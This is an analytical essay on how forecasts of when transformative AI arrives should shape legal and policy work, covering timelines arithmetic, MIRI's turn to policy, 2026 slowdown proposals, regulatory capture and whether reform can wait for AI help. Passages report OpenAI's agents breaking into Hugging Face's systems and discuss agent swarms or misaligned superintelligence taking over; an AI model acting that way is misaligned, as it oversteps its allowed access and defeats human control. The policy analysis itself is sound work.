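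Legal work falls on both sides of their division. On this advice, an experienced lawyer drafting compulsory safety tests should plan for an early arrival, while one designing constitutional limits on a president's use of AI should plan for a late one. A foundation might also be right to fund a law school programme even if its most experienced policy staff would be wrong to join it. MacAskill and Taylor mention a similar case in politics, where supporting candidates for state or junior national offices is more valuable if AI comes late, because those candidates then have time to rise.

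Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives further reasons why the same effort might achieve more under some arrival dates than others. Plans for early dates can be more precise, because the technology and the balance of power between countries will probably look much as they do now. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years, which gives them a reason to plan for later dates. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt safety rules also has a reason to plan for later dates.

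How dangerous people think AI is can affect whether they prepare for an early or a late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to lie in worlds where AI arrives unusually early, and prepare for those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AI arrives late, and focus on late arrival because success is more achievable there. Two people with the same forecast of when AI will arrive could therefore disagree about a ten-year legal project because one is more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe.

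Delaney also sorts policy work differently from Campos and Ace, who expected national policy to do little if AGI came before 2030. Delaney thinks work on US government policy matters on almost any timeline. Work on the internal rules of AI companies can matter on very short ones, while policy in China and in middle powers matters more if AI takes longer.

### Leaving the slow work until later

Delaney's other argument for preparing for early dates concerns the order of work. Someone who prepares for 2028 can still turn to slower plans if transformative AI has not arrived by then, but someone who prepares for 2040 cannot get the time back if it arrives in 2028. A stronger version is that work for late dates loses almost nothing by waiting, so everyone should do the urgent work now and the slow work later, if AI has still not arrived. MacAskill and Taylor offer some support for this, noting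 that people who do research for early dates form a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

Delaney objects that some slow work has steps that must be done in order over several years, and nobody can rush it at the end. Building a community is one example, because each group of new members recruits and trains the next. Some international agreements may be another, since governments might have to agree on what to measure and try out ways of inspecting each other's data centres before they could negotiate limits. Extra money and staff in the final year would not replace the earlier steps.

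Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gives a rough idea of how much a delay reduces a project's value. A project that would finish in January 2033 had a 37% chance of finishing in time. If its backers postponed it by one four-year presidential term, the chance fell to 24%. With r at zero, the delay would reduce the project's expected value by about a third. That is a substantial loss, though four years of good urgent work might be worth it.

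People who wait also have to recognise when to switch. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to clear until events are very close, and that only blunt, hurried responses will be possible by then. A lawyer who always expects transformative AI in three years will always have a reason to take another six-month contract, and could spend fifteen years doing so.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates somewhat stronger overall, and suggests that people might plan for their 30th percentile, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that was around the start of 2029, less than three years after Ord's essay. On Ord's own forecast it was more than five years away, so the six-year liability research might just have been finished in time. Whether the rule leaves time for slow work therefore depends on the forecast.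 Delaney also calls any single target simplistic, since in principle people should weigh the effects of their work across all the possible dates. Even people with identical forecasts should specialise, because staff at leading AI companies are well placed to act if AI comes very soon, while high-school students will mostly matter if it comes later.

### Measures that help on any timeline

These calculations would hardly matter if the same actions were best whenever AI arrived. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (July 2022), Brundage, then working at OpenAI, argued that the same work was needed whatever the date: improving how developers assess and manage risk, getting capable and well-meaning people into companies and governments, and getting serious AI regulation started. Brundage added that managing the risks of current systems would give people practice for later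 ones. Brundage allowed an exception for extremes, such as AGI in one year compared with AGI in 100.

Brundage asked for realistic cases in which different dates within a reasonable range lead to very different policy conclusions. Campos and Ace offered one that December, in a post that linked to the essay. Readers had already raised others. One pointed out that a technology with a 30-year lead time is less than half as important if your median for AGI is 20 years away, which is what the formula gives when r is zero. Another, who did technical research, would scale up the best existing methods with 5 years left, look for new concepts with 10, and work more on building the field with 20. The change from 5 years to 10 mattered far more to this researcher than the change from 20 to 25.

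The same arithmetic makes Brundage's claim harder to defend now. When most people debated whether AGI was 15 or 30 years away, a law that took three years was worth starting in either case. Some forecasters now give a large probability to AGI arriving within the next year, while Ord's 80% interval extends to a century. This gap is close to the contrast Brundage had set aside as extreme.

Clark's 2025 list of "no regret" measures is narrower, and includes outside evaluation of AI models and government monitoring of the economy. Most of the measures either help institutions notice and handle the changes AI brings or help companies build and secure better technology. Clark worried about going further on the assumption that AI would come early. Compulsory third-party testing would add cost and delay to AI development. Campaigners who dramatised a particular misuse might lose their audience if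 it never happened, and might also give someone the idea. The formula discounts slow work for the chance that AI comes early, but it doesn't discount fast work for the damage that measures like these could do if AI comes late.

In their April 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between government measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives and those that depend on the timing. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a quite different technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. They want policymakers to state such assumptions openly and reconsider them when the evidence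 changes, for example if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own.

One argument is that governments should plan for an early date because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Evaluation staff hired in the 2020s, for example, would still be useful if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050. But premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the studies that never happen. People can also use the argument to justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

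A capable public evaluator is therefore easier to justify under different forecasts than a law that requires companies to submit to its tests. Brundage listed "serious AI regulation" among the things to start on any timeline, but whether a particular law belongs on that list depends on its details. A legislature could set up and staff an evaluation office now, and write the compulsory tests later if models became more dangerous. The office would need enough access to unreleased models to detect the danger in time. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before its developer sells access to it.

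Preparing for unemployment is harder to postpone. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments respond to job losses and wage changes as they appear. But retraining programmes and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waited for mass layoffs before starting would leave workers unprotected when they most needed help.

Some measures are worth starting on any timeline but may not be finished in time if the timeline is short. Sarma and colleagues say that many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines, and they advise governments to begin at once with the ones that can be carried out quickly.

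Brundage had partly changed position by October 2024, when *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* was published. Brundage still thought many policy actions were fairly independent of the exact date, but had come to believe that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. That made credible evidence about the pace of AI more useful than the 2022 essay had suggested. Dates had also started to affect which legal work Brundage favoured. Brundage expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most, which left little time to set up entirely new institutions. Using existing legal powers and shaping how officials implemented the EU's AI Act were therefore of particular interest.

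## When does an early date lead people to work on law?

Some laws could change the arrival date, which the lawyer has so far only tried to forecast. A statute that made companies wait between models, or a treaty that limited the computing power anyone could use for training, would delay transformative AI and give every unfinished project more time. If a law pushed back every date in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by four years, a project due in January 2033 would have a 72% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrived, up from 37%.

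Someone who expects AI early may therefore take up law for the same reason that others leave it. Suppose a researcher thinks that making advanced AI safe will take ten years of technical work, and expects to have four. More technical work will help little unless somebody finds the other six years. The value of trying to win a delay is roughly:

gain from working on a delay = q × (p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ is the chance that technical research finishes in time without a delay, p₂ is the chance with one, and q is how much the person's work raises the chance of a delay. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 60%, and a campaigner makes the delay two percentage points more likely. The campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of finishing in time. If the chance without a delay were already 50%, the same campaign would add only 0.2 percentage points.

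An early date lowers p₁, which makes a delay more valuable, but it also leaves less time to pass laws, which lowers q. The advice therefore depends on whether technical research and legislation can each be done quickly enough.

| | Law can act in time | Law cannot act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research can finish in time | Do both. Researchers develop the safety methods, and lawyers write rules that make every company use them. | Work on the research, and persuade companies to adopt the results voluntarily. |
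| Technical research cannot finish in time | Work on laws that slow or stop the most advanced AI, then use the extra time for research. | Back the least unlikely plan, or prepare for the chance that AI arrives later than expected. |

Campos and Ace's 2022 advice to work on company rules belongs in the right-hand column. Advice from someone who shared their forecast but had more faith in legislatures would go in the left-hand column.

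### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, spent most of the 2010s on technical research into alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2023 it put policy and public communication first. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

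Well before then, in December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it spent the next two years looking for better plans. It didn't turn to governments at that point because it thought a worldwide agreement to stop would be even harder to achieve than a technical solution.

Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Policymakers and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed its shift toward policy to having less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments. By May, MIRI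 aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024).

MIRI turned to law partly because it expected AGI early, but that wasn't enough by itself. It gave up on its main research programme about three years before it did so, and in between it mainly changed its view of what governments might do. Its forecasts were also less extreme than its reputation suggests. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expected wait for AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Nine years seemed short to MIRI because it thought alignment was so hard. Someone who thought alignment needed only three more years of work could have made the same forecast and continued technical research.

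Bourgon said policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. This is a form of institution-building and would take years to do well.

One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote, expecting little regulatory success within one to three years and wanting MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, above all on how to measure safety for a standard. MIRI did go some way in this direction, and an end-of-year update from MIRI (2024) mentions forthcoming papers from a technical governance team. A reader of Bourgon's post objected more harshly that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical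 research. If so, an early date could reduce technical work without achieving anything in law.

### Triage

In January 2025, an essay addressed to people in AI safety drew a more mixed lesson from shorter forecasts. It advised them to discount heavily any plan that needed several years. It considered national legislation like SB 1047 less promising under President Trump, along with work with the EU and Britain. But it still recommended political work through public communication, contacts in the new administration, and proposals that Republicans might support. It also recommended jobs at the leading AI companies. The shorter forecasts affected which governance work looked worthwhile, but the American election probably mattered just as much.

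Late in 2024, Brundage argued that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. People who could improve AI governance, Brundage said, should be acting within months, "not planning for ways to have an impact several years from now". This advice encourages work on legislation but crowds out slower work, and Brundage justified both effects on the grounds that advanced AI was near.

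The deadline passed without such a law. Brundage's early-2026 essay on triage lowered the goal to removing perhaps 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort possible in a slower world. The figures are a rule of thumb with no calculation behind them. Brundage hoped that governments could still avoid the worst outcomes, such as an AI-designed weapon that kills billions or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, but thought they would probably not avoid all the less extreme but still terrible ones. These included an unjust economic transition that causes widespread suffering and suicides, a rushed overhaul of education, terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions, and decades of AI-backed totalitarian rule in a few countries. Society would also miss many easy benefits because nobody pursued them.

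Brundage had given up on some slow work that people could have started earlier. Governments cut public health budgets in 2025 when they could have been ordering vaccines in advance. State or federal rules requiring audits might have created enough demand to train many more auditors by the end of 2026. Brundage now recommended stronger state laws that built on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a federal compromise before the November elections. Others in AI policy said that Congress was broken and that nothing happens in an election year, but Brundage thought this view made inaction more likely. Brundage also asked readers to consider donating to AVERI, though most of the listed losses would not bring it business.

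### The 2026 proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. The letter gave no date for this automation, but its argument depends on the date being near. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

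An open letter from employees at frontier AI companies asked only for the ability to slow down later, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, although the CNN report by Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented it as a call to slow down. Inspection methods, diplomatic agreements and government expertise all take time to build, and if they didn't exist when a slowdown was needed, only bad options would be left. The letter is therefore a case of people starting work that takes a long time because they think advanced AI is close.

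Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but most of their colleagues did not. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Those who signed did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. An OpenAI researcher feared that the new governance tools would sprawl.

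Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in June that the slowness of government was a reason to legislate now, not to work elsewhere as Campos and Ace had concluded. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory testing for risks including biological weapons and loss of control.

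By September Amodei also wanted AI to slow down. His first reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

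Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, this means p₂ is much higher than p₁ even for a short delay. MIRI thinks a year or two would change little, so it wants a moratorium with no end date.

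On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states might get ahead.

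Critics who want a stronger law think these waits are far too short. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei says researchers need. But older models could continue doing research during each wait, so the real delay would be smaller. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

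Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what the company will do than its chief executive's essays. A draft bill that its lobbyists had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Those terms reflect little belief that AI may soon escape human control. They also fit poorly with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June framework in which the company said any override of state law should be "surgical".

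Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called Amodei's November essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Bullock noted that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and didn't believe its terms were an accident. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, with states largely free to go further. Bullock proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

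### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules or officials meant to restrain them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, after it supported SB 53. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes Clark's reply that Anthropic backed a state law only because Congress had made no progress, and that thresholds could protect start-ups.

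Sacks renewed his criticism in September 2026, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. To him, asking for their preferred regulations first looked like blackmail. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up can't, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. In his September essay, Amodei asked for audits and didn't mention product liability.

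Critics also question the auditors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. On the left, Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) objects that the July letter would let a few companies define the dangers and write the rules. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, who want much stricter limits, also worry about companies capturing the regulator. They think a regulator that can't tell which models are dangerous would end up giving companies a stamp of approval.

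The complaint about conflicts of interest is a good reason to have government staff do the testing, or to choose evaluators with no ties to the companies. The claim that the leading companies can simply slow down is weaker. Townhall itself puts the best open models only about four months behind, so a company that stopped alone for that long could lose its lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they could break antitrust law. The cost argument depends on who has to comply. The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", a federal draft from June, would impose its main duties only on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

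If the critics are right about Anthropic's motives, its proposals are little evidence that short timelines lead people to work on law, because the company would want such rules no matter when it expected AGI. That explanation doesn't apply to MIRI, which sells no models and wants to shut down the whole industry.

### Which laws gain from an early date

Emergency powers, disclosure duties and pauses can take effect soon after a legislature passes them. Liability doctrine, standards, agency expertise and treaties usually take longer. Proposals for all seven appeared in 2026.

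| Form of law | What it could do within two years | What it needs to work | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Stop a model at once | Officials who can recognise the danger | Frontier Act; AI Kill Switch Act |
| Disclosure duties | Produce reports within months | Staff who can read and check them | Frontier Act; June federal draft |
| Pauses and waiting periods | Delay the next model | A clear definition of the models covered, and inspection | Amodei's outline; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
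| Liability doctrine | Make companies more careful if they expect to be sued | Court cases, usually after harm | Liability rules planned by House Democrats |
| Standards | Supply drafts and voluntary guidance | Research and agreement among experts | Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Agency expertise | Grow as the agency hires | Money, and pay that can attract engineers | New under secretary in the Frontier Act |
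| Treaties | Begin talks and set up hotlines | Rival governments willing to allow checks | The July letter |

An early date makes treaties more attractive, even though they are slow, at least to people who want to slow AI down. MIRI, the July signatories and Amodei all want some form of international agreement, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join one. If he is right, a treaty would take a long time and have little chance of success, which is the usual complaint about slow reform.

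Liability has fared worse. Judges develop it case by case, and a judgment in 2031 can't prevent a disaster in 2028. But Sacks argues that liability already works, because OpenAI and Anthropic face huge claims if their products enable a serious cyberattack. A company can become more careful before any verdict. He also says that the approval regime the companies want would supersede product liability. The June draft generally would not, because it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but keep state laws of general application, which normally include product liability.

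Congress kept working on slower subjects in 2026 while it considered urgent bills. The 269-page June draft covered research, the workforce and international cooperation, including work on standards, as well as duties for frontier developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two members of the House responded to the Hugging Face break-in with a bill that would have NIST work out how to detect and control AI agents. After winning the midterms, House Democrats planned both independent testing and rules on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relays a Reuters report. The break-in seems to have prompted much of this activity, so short timelines don't explain all of it. A bill's contents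 also don't show how many people are doing the slow work it calls for.

Urgent laws depend on that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. If CAISI didn't finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. The institute adds that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

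Governments may lack technical staff as well as speed. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. An agency with more technical staff might have known that the order would cut off all users.

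### Whether a first statute builds institutions

Supporters of quick legislation reply that a first law can create the bodies that slow work needs. The Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) argues that Congress will never write technical requirements fast enough, but can set lasting principles and direct NIST to develop the tests. The Frontier Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent assessors.

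OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which gets its enforcement powers from the AI Act, offers some support for this. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents. But OpenAI also told the public about the break-in, so it might have told European officials even if no law required it.

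A first statute can also hinder later ones. Mowshowitz says in *AI #179 Part 2* that the Frontier Act would leave CAISI out and give enforcement to the new under secretary. If that official had no interest in enforcing the Act, nobody else could, because it would also permanently override state rules. Mowshowitz had not yet studied the full bill, and still called it a real attempt.

The June draft would override state laws on AI development for only three years. If superhuman AI arrives in the 2040s, states will have plenty of time to legislate again after the override ends. But for someone who expects it in 2027, the override is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because it would still be in force when the AI arrived.

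## Can institutional reform wait until AI can help with it?

If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, our lawyer could leave the liability research to it. Work that takes a person six years might take an AI an afternoon. For the same reason, people could postpone much larger reforms, such as rewriting a constitution or negotiating a treaty. People with short timelines therefore have a reason to neglect institutions now, even if they think institutions will matter a great deal later.

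MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject the most sweeping form of the argument, which is that alignment is the only thing to work on today. The reasoning is that if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything, it will either be badly misaligned and take over, so that other reforms won't matter, or be aligned, so that people can ask it to solve their other problems.

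They accept that some kinds of work can wait for AI. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, someone who searches for new drugs without it today mainly helps patients who need them before then. A lawyer might spend four years modernising bankruptcy law and finish a year before AI could have done it better. In the expected-value formula, such work keeps almost none of its value after AI arrives.

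### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to be good at many of the tasks that make reform slow. AI advisers could predict the effects of a policy, design better regulations and find old ones to repeal. AI diplomats could reach agreements that people can't. Negotiations sometimes fail because a government would have to reveal a secret to get a good deal. Two AI diplomats could share their governments' secrets, agree on a text and then forget everything else. Other AI systems could check that both sides keep their promises.

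Some officials already use AI for legal work. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that he had asked models to list every legal power available to him on an issue. Young government staff were drafting statutes with AI, though Ball warned that a model asked to write a whole statute would make mistakes. Models have become much stronger since then.

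Ball also doubts that today's institutions are worth extending. In the same interview, for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he expected AGI to change the nature of government. He asked why anyone would work hard to make ageing institutions govern AGI, and preferred to wait and see what new kinds of institution became possible. The American state might shrink towards its 18th-century form, with people making the political decisions and machines doing most of the administration. If so, an agency designed around thousands of civil servants could be obsolete before it was fully staffed.

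His other worry was that early rules would lock in mistakes. In 2025 nobody knew how future models would learn new skills on the job. They might hold much more text in their working memory, which would change little for regulators, or they might rewrite themselves as they worked, so that a model could become dangerous after passing its tests. A law written for the first kind might fail on the second. Ball also feared that rules could harm open-source AI, which he thought might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and so cause the concentration of power that lawmakers wanted to prevent.

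People who expect slow change can be just as wary of early rules. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Someone's opposition to early regulation is therefore poor evidence that they have short timelines.

Ball is mostly waiting for information rather than for AI to do the work. He opposed SB 1047 for most of 2024, though its final amendments brought him closer to supporting it. Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were in sight. He later supported SB 53. He also favours acting early on well-defined threats, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption,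 and on transparency rules that would help in almost any future.

Wiblin objected that people who wait until a danger is visible may not have time to build what they need, while an early law can be tested and corrected. Ball replied that democratic governments are supposed to react to what people want, and that being 60% or 70% confident in a forecast isn't enough to impose rules on millions. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, which could leave time to watch before legislating. For someone who expects it in 2027, the evidence and the danger may come within months of each other.

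### Which reforms can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask three questions to decide whether a problem can wait. Will it arise before AI can help with it? Will the chance to deal with it disappear before then? Could work done now bring AI's help sooner, improve it, or change who gets it? If the answer to all three is no, people can mostly leave the problem alone. They put nanotechnology in this group, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

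Applied to legal work, the test gives results like these:

| Reform | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modernising bankruptcy law | Mostly | A later AI could help, and the delay closes off few options |
| Limits on a president's use of AI in the army and police | No | A leader could seize power first and then control the AI |
| An agreement between rivals to share the benefits of AI | No | The winner would have no reason to sign |
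| Rules that let officials use advanced AI safely | No | Without them, government may not get the help it is waiting for |
| Detailed tests for future models | Partly | The details depend on the models, but an agency can hire testers now |

The most serious problem with waiting is that somebody has to control the AI that is supposed to help. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country or a company. If the group kept control until superintelligence arrived, nobody else could use the superintelligence to restore the balance of power. One critic replied that AI able to help people seize power might come only a few months before AI able to seize it for itself. If so, laws against a human takeover would protect people for a shorter time, but legislators would still have to pass them in advance.

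Bargains between rivals may also have to come early. Suppose a government thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything. A guaranteed 20% share would give it the same amount on average, without the 80% risk of getting nothing. Most governments would prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth more to them than the last fifth. A government that had already won would have no reason to give up everything for a share. But a promise made before the race only helps if the winner keeps it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to ensure the winner will do so and suggest that AI could help, so governments might have to sign before anyone can enforce the agreement.

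Other opportunities disappear because people and institutions are slow. Presidents and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before it. Officials will need some understanding of AI before they can judge its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that superintelligence would greatly speed up every treaty negotiation. Early agreements can also last, as the previous major agreement on outer space had for nearly 60 years, almost unchanged, when MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted major new ones by about 2027.

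Governments also need some reform before they can accept AI's help. Ball told Wiblin that freedom-of-information laws could expose officials' questions to a chatbot, and that agencies that had cut staff couldn't move the savings into their technology budgets to pay for AI. Young staff got round such obstacles by using their personal accounts. An AI that could draft an excellent statute would be of limited use to a department that couldn't buy it or show it confidential papers. Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists improving slow institutions among the tasks feasible only if people start before AI progress accelerates.

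Alignment, the one task that the sweeping argument leaves for today, may itself need law. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses? Engineers can train a model to follow an answer, but lawyers and the public have to help decide what that answer should be. They need to do so before the government relies on such a model, which could be long before superintelligence exists.

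### If the first rules are permanent

People can usually correct a bad decision later, because dictators die, soldiers refuse orders and voters change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could remove these safeguards. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Two countries could sign an agreement that machines would enforce forever, even if both came to regret it. A world government could use similar methods to preserve its constitution.

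Ball, who now runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, has come to emphasise a related danger. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can handle policing and administration, and data centres can supply the revenue, a state may no longer need its people's consent. Citizens could keep voting and still lose their power. Ball doubts that written rights alone would protect them, so this isn't simply an argument for passing more laws. But the danger does make it risky to postpone all thought about institutions until the balance of power has changed.

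People may also lose the ability to reform institutions because they stop practising. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that keep bypassing human judgement because it is slow. Within 15 to 20 years, human capacity in the simulation falls too low to recover; common safeguards delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a speculative model, not from data on governments, but anyone who plans to wait for AI's help has to assume that people will still be able to judge it when it comes.

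Permanence is also a reason to be careful about acting early, since a mistaken rule could last as long as a dictator. The best candidates for early action are therefore rules that keep later choices open, such as limits on concentrated power and agreements that expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a treaty that would, at least for a time, ban sending probes to settle space beyond the Solar System without wide approval. Countries would have to sign it early so that people could use superintelligence to help them think about how to share the stars before anyone claimed them.

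### The wait calculation

A space probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 might arrive after one launched in 2040, because the later probe would have better engines. Working out whether to launch now or later is known as the wait calculation. In early 2025 an AI safety researcher applied it to technical research, where AI was quickly reducing the time needed to write code. The researcher judged that half of their own 2024 papers had been mistimed. One relied so heavily on already outdated models that the same study would have been easier and more relevant in 2026.

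Suppose a project would take four years with today's tools, tools double in speed every year, and the team must keep whatever tools it starts with. If the team waits t years to start, it finishes after t + 4/2ᵗ years. A reform might instead need one year of research and drafting, which the tools speed up, and three years of consultations, votes and preparation for compliance, which they don't.

| Start | Technical project ends | Reform ends |
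|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| After 1 year | Year 3 | Year 4.5 |
| After 2 years | Year 3 | Year 5.25 |
| After 3 years | Year 3.5 | About year 6.1 |

The technical team finishes earliest, just before the end of year 3, if it waits about a year and a half to start. Any wait makes the reformers finish later. If tools double in speed every year, waiting helps a team finish sooner only when the work they speed up would take more than about 17 months with today's tools.

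This seems to favour postponing some technical work and starting institutional work now. But the technical result depends on the team keeping its first tools throughout. Unlike a spacecraft, which can't change engines on the way, a researcher can switch to a better coding assistant the day it comes out. If the team could upgrade continuously, it would finish in about 1.9 years by starting now. Waiting a year would then delay the result by four months but save eight months of work, which might still be worthwhile if the team had something urgent to do in the meantime.

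Some legal projects also gain from waiting. The European standards committee had to work out how to test AI systems as well as get its members to agree. A standard that needed three years of research and one year of procedure would be ready in four years if the committee started now. If the committee waited a year and AI could then halve the research time, the standard would be ready six months sooner.

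Procedure is sometimes fast, as the EU's Digital Omnibus showed. But that law moved quickly because a deadline was close, not because tools had improved, so nobody can count on procedure getting faster as AI improves.

A statute can also resemble the spacecraft. Legislators may not return to it for years after passing it, so it continues to reflect what they understood about AI at the time. Ball expects this to happen to rules that, like SB 53's, cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Legislators can reduce the problem by leaving technical details to guidance that an agency can revise.

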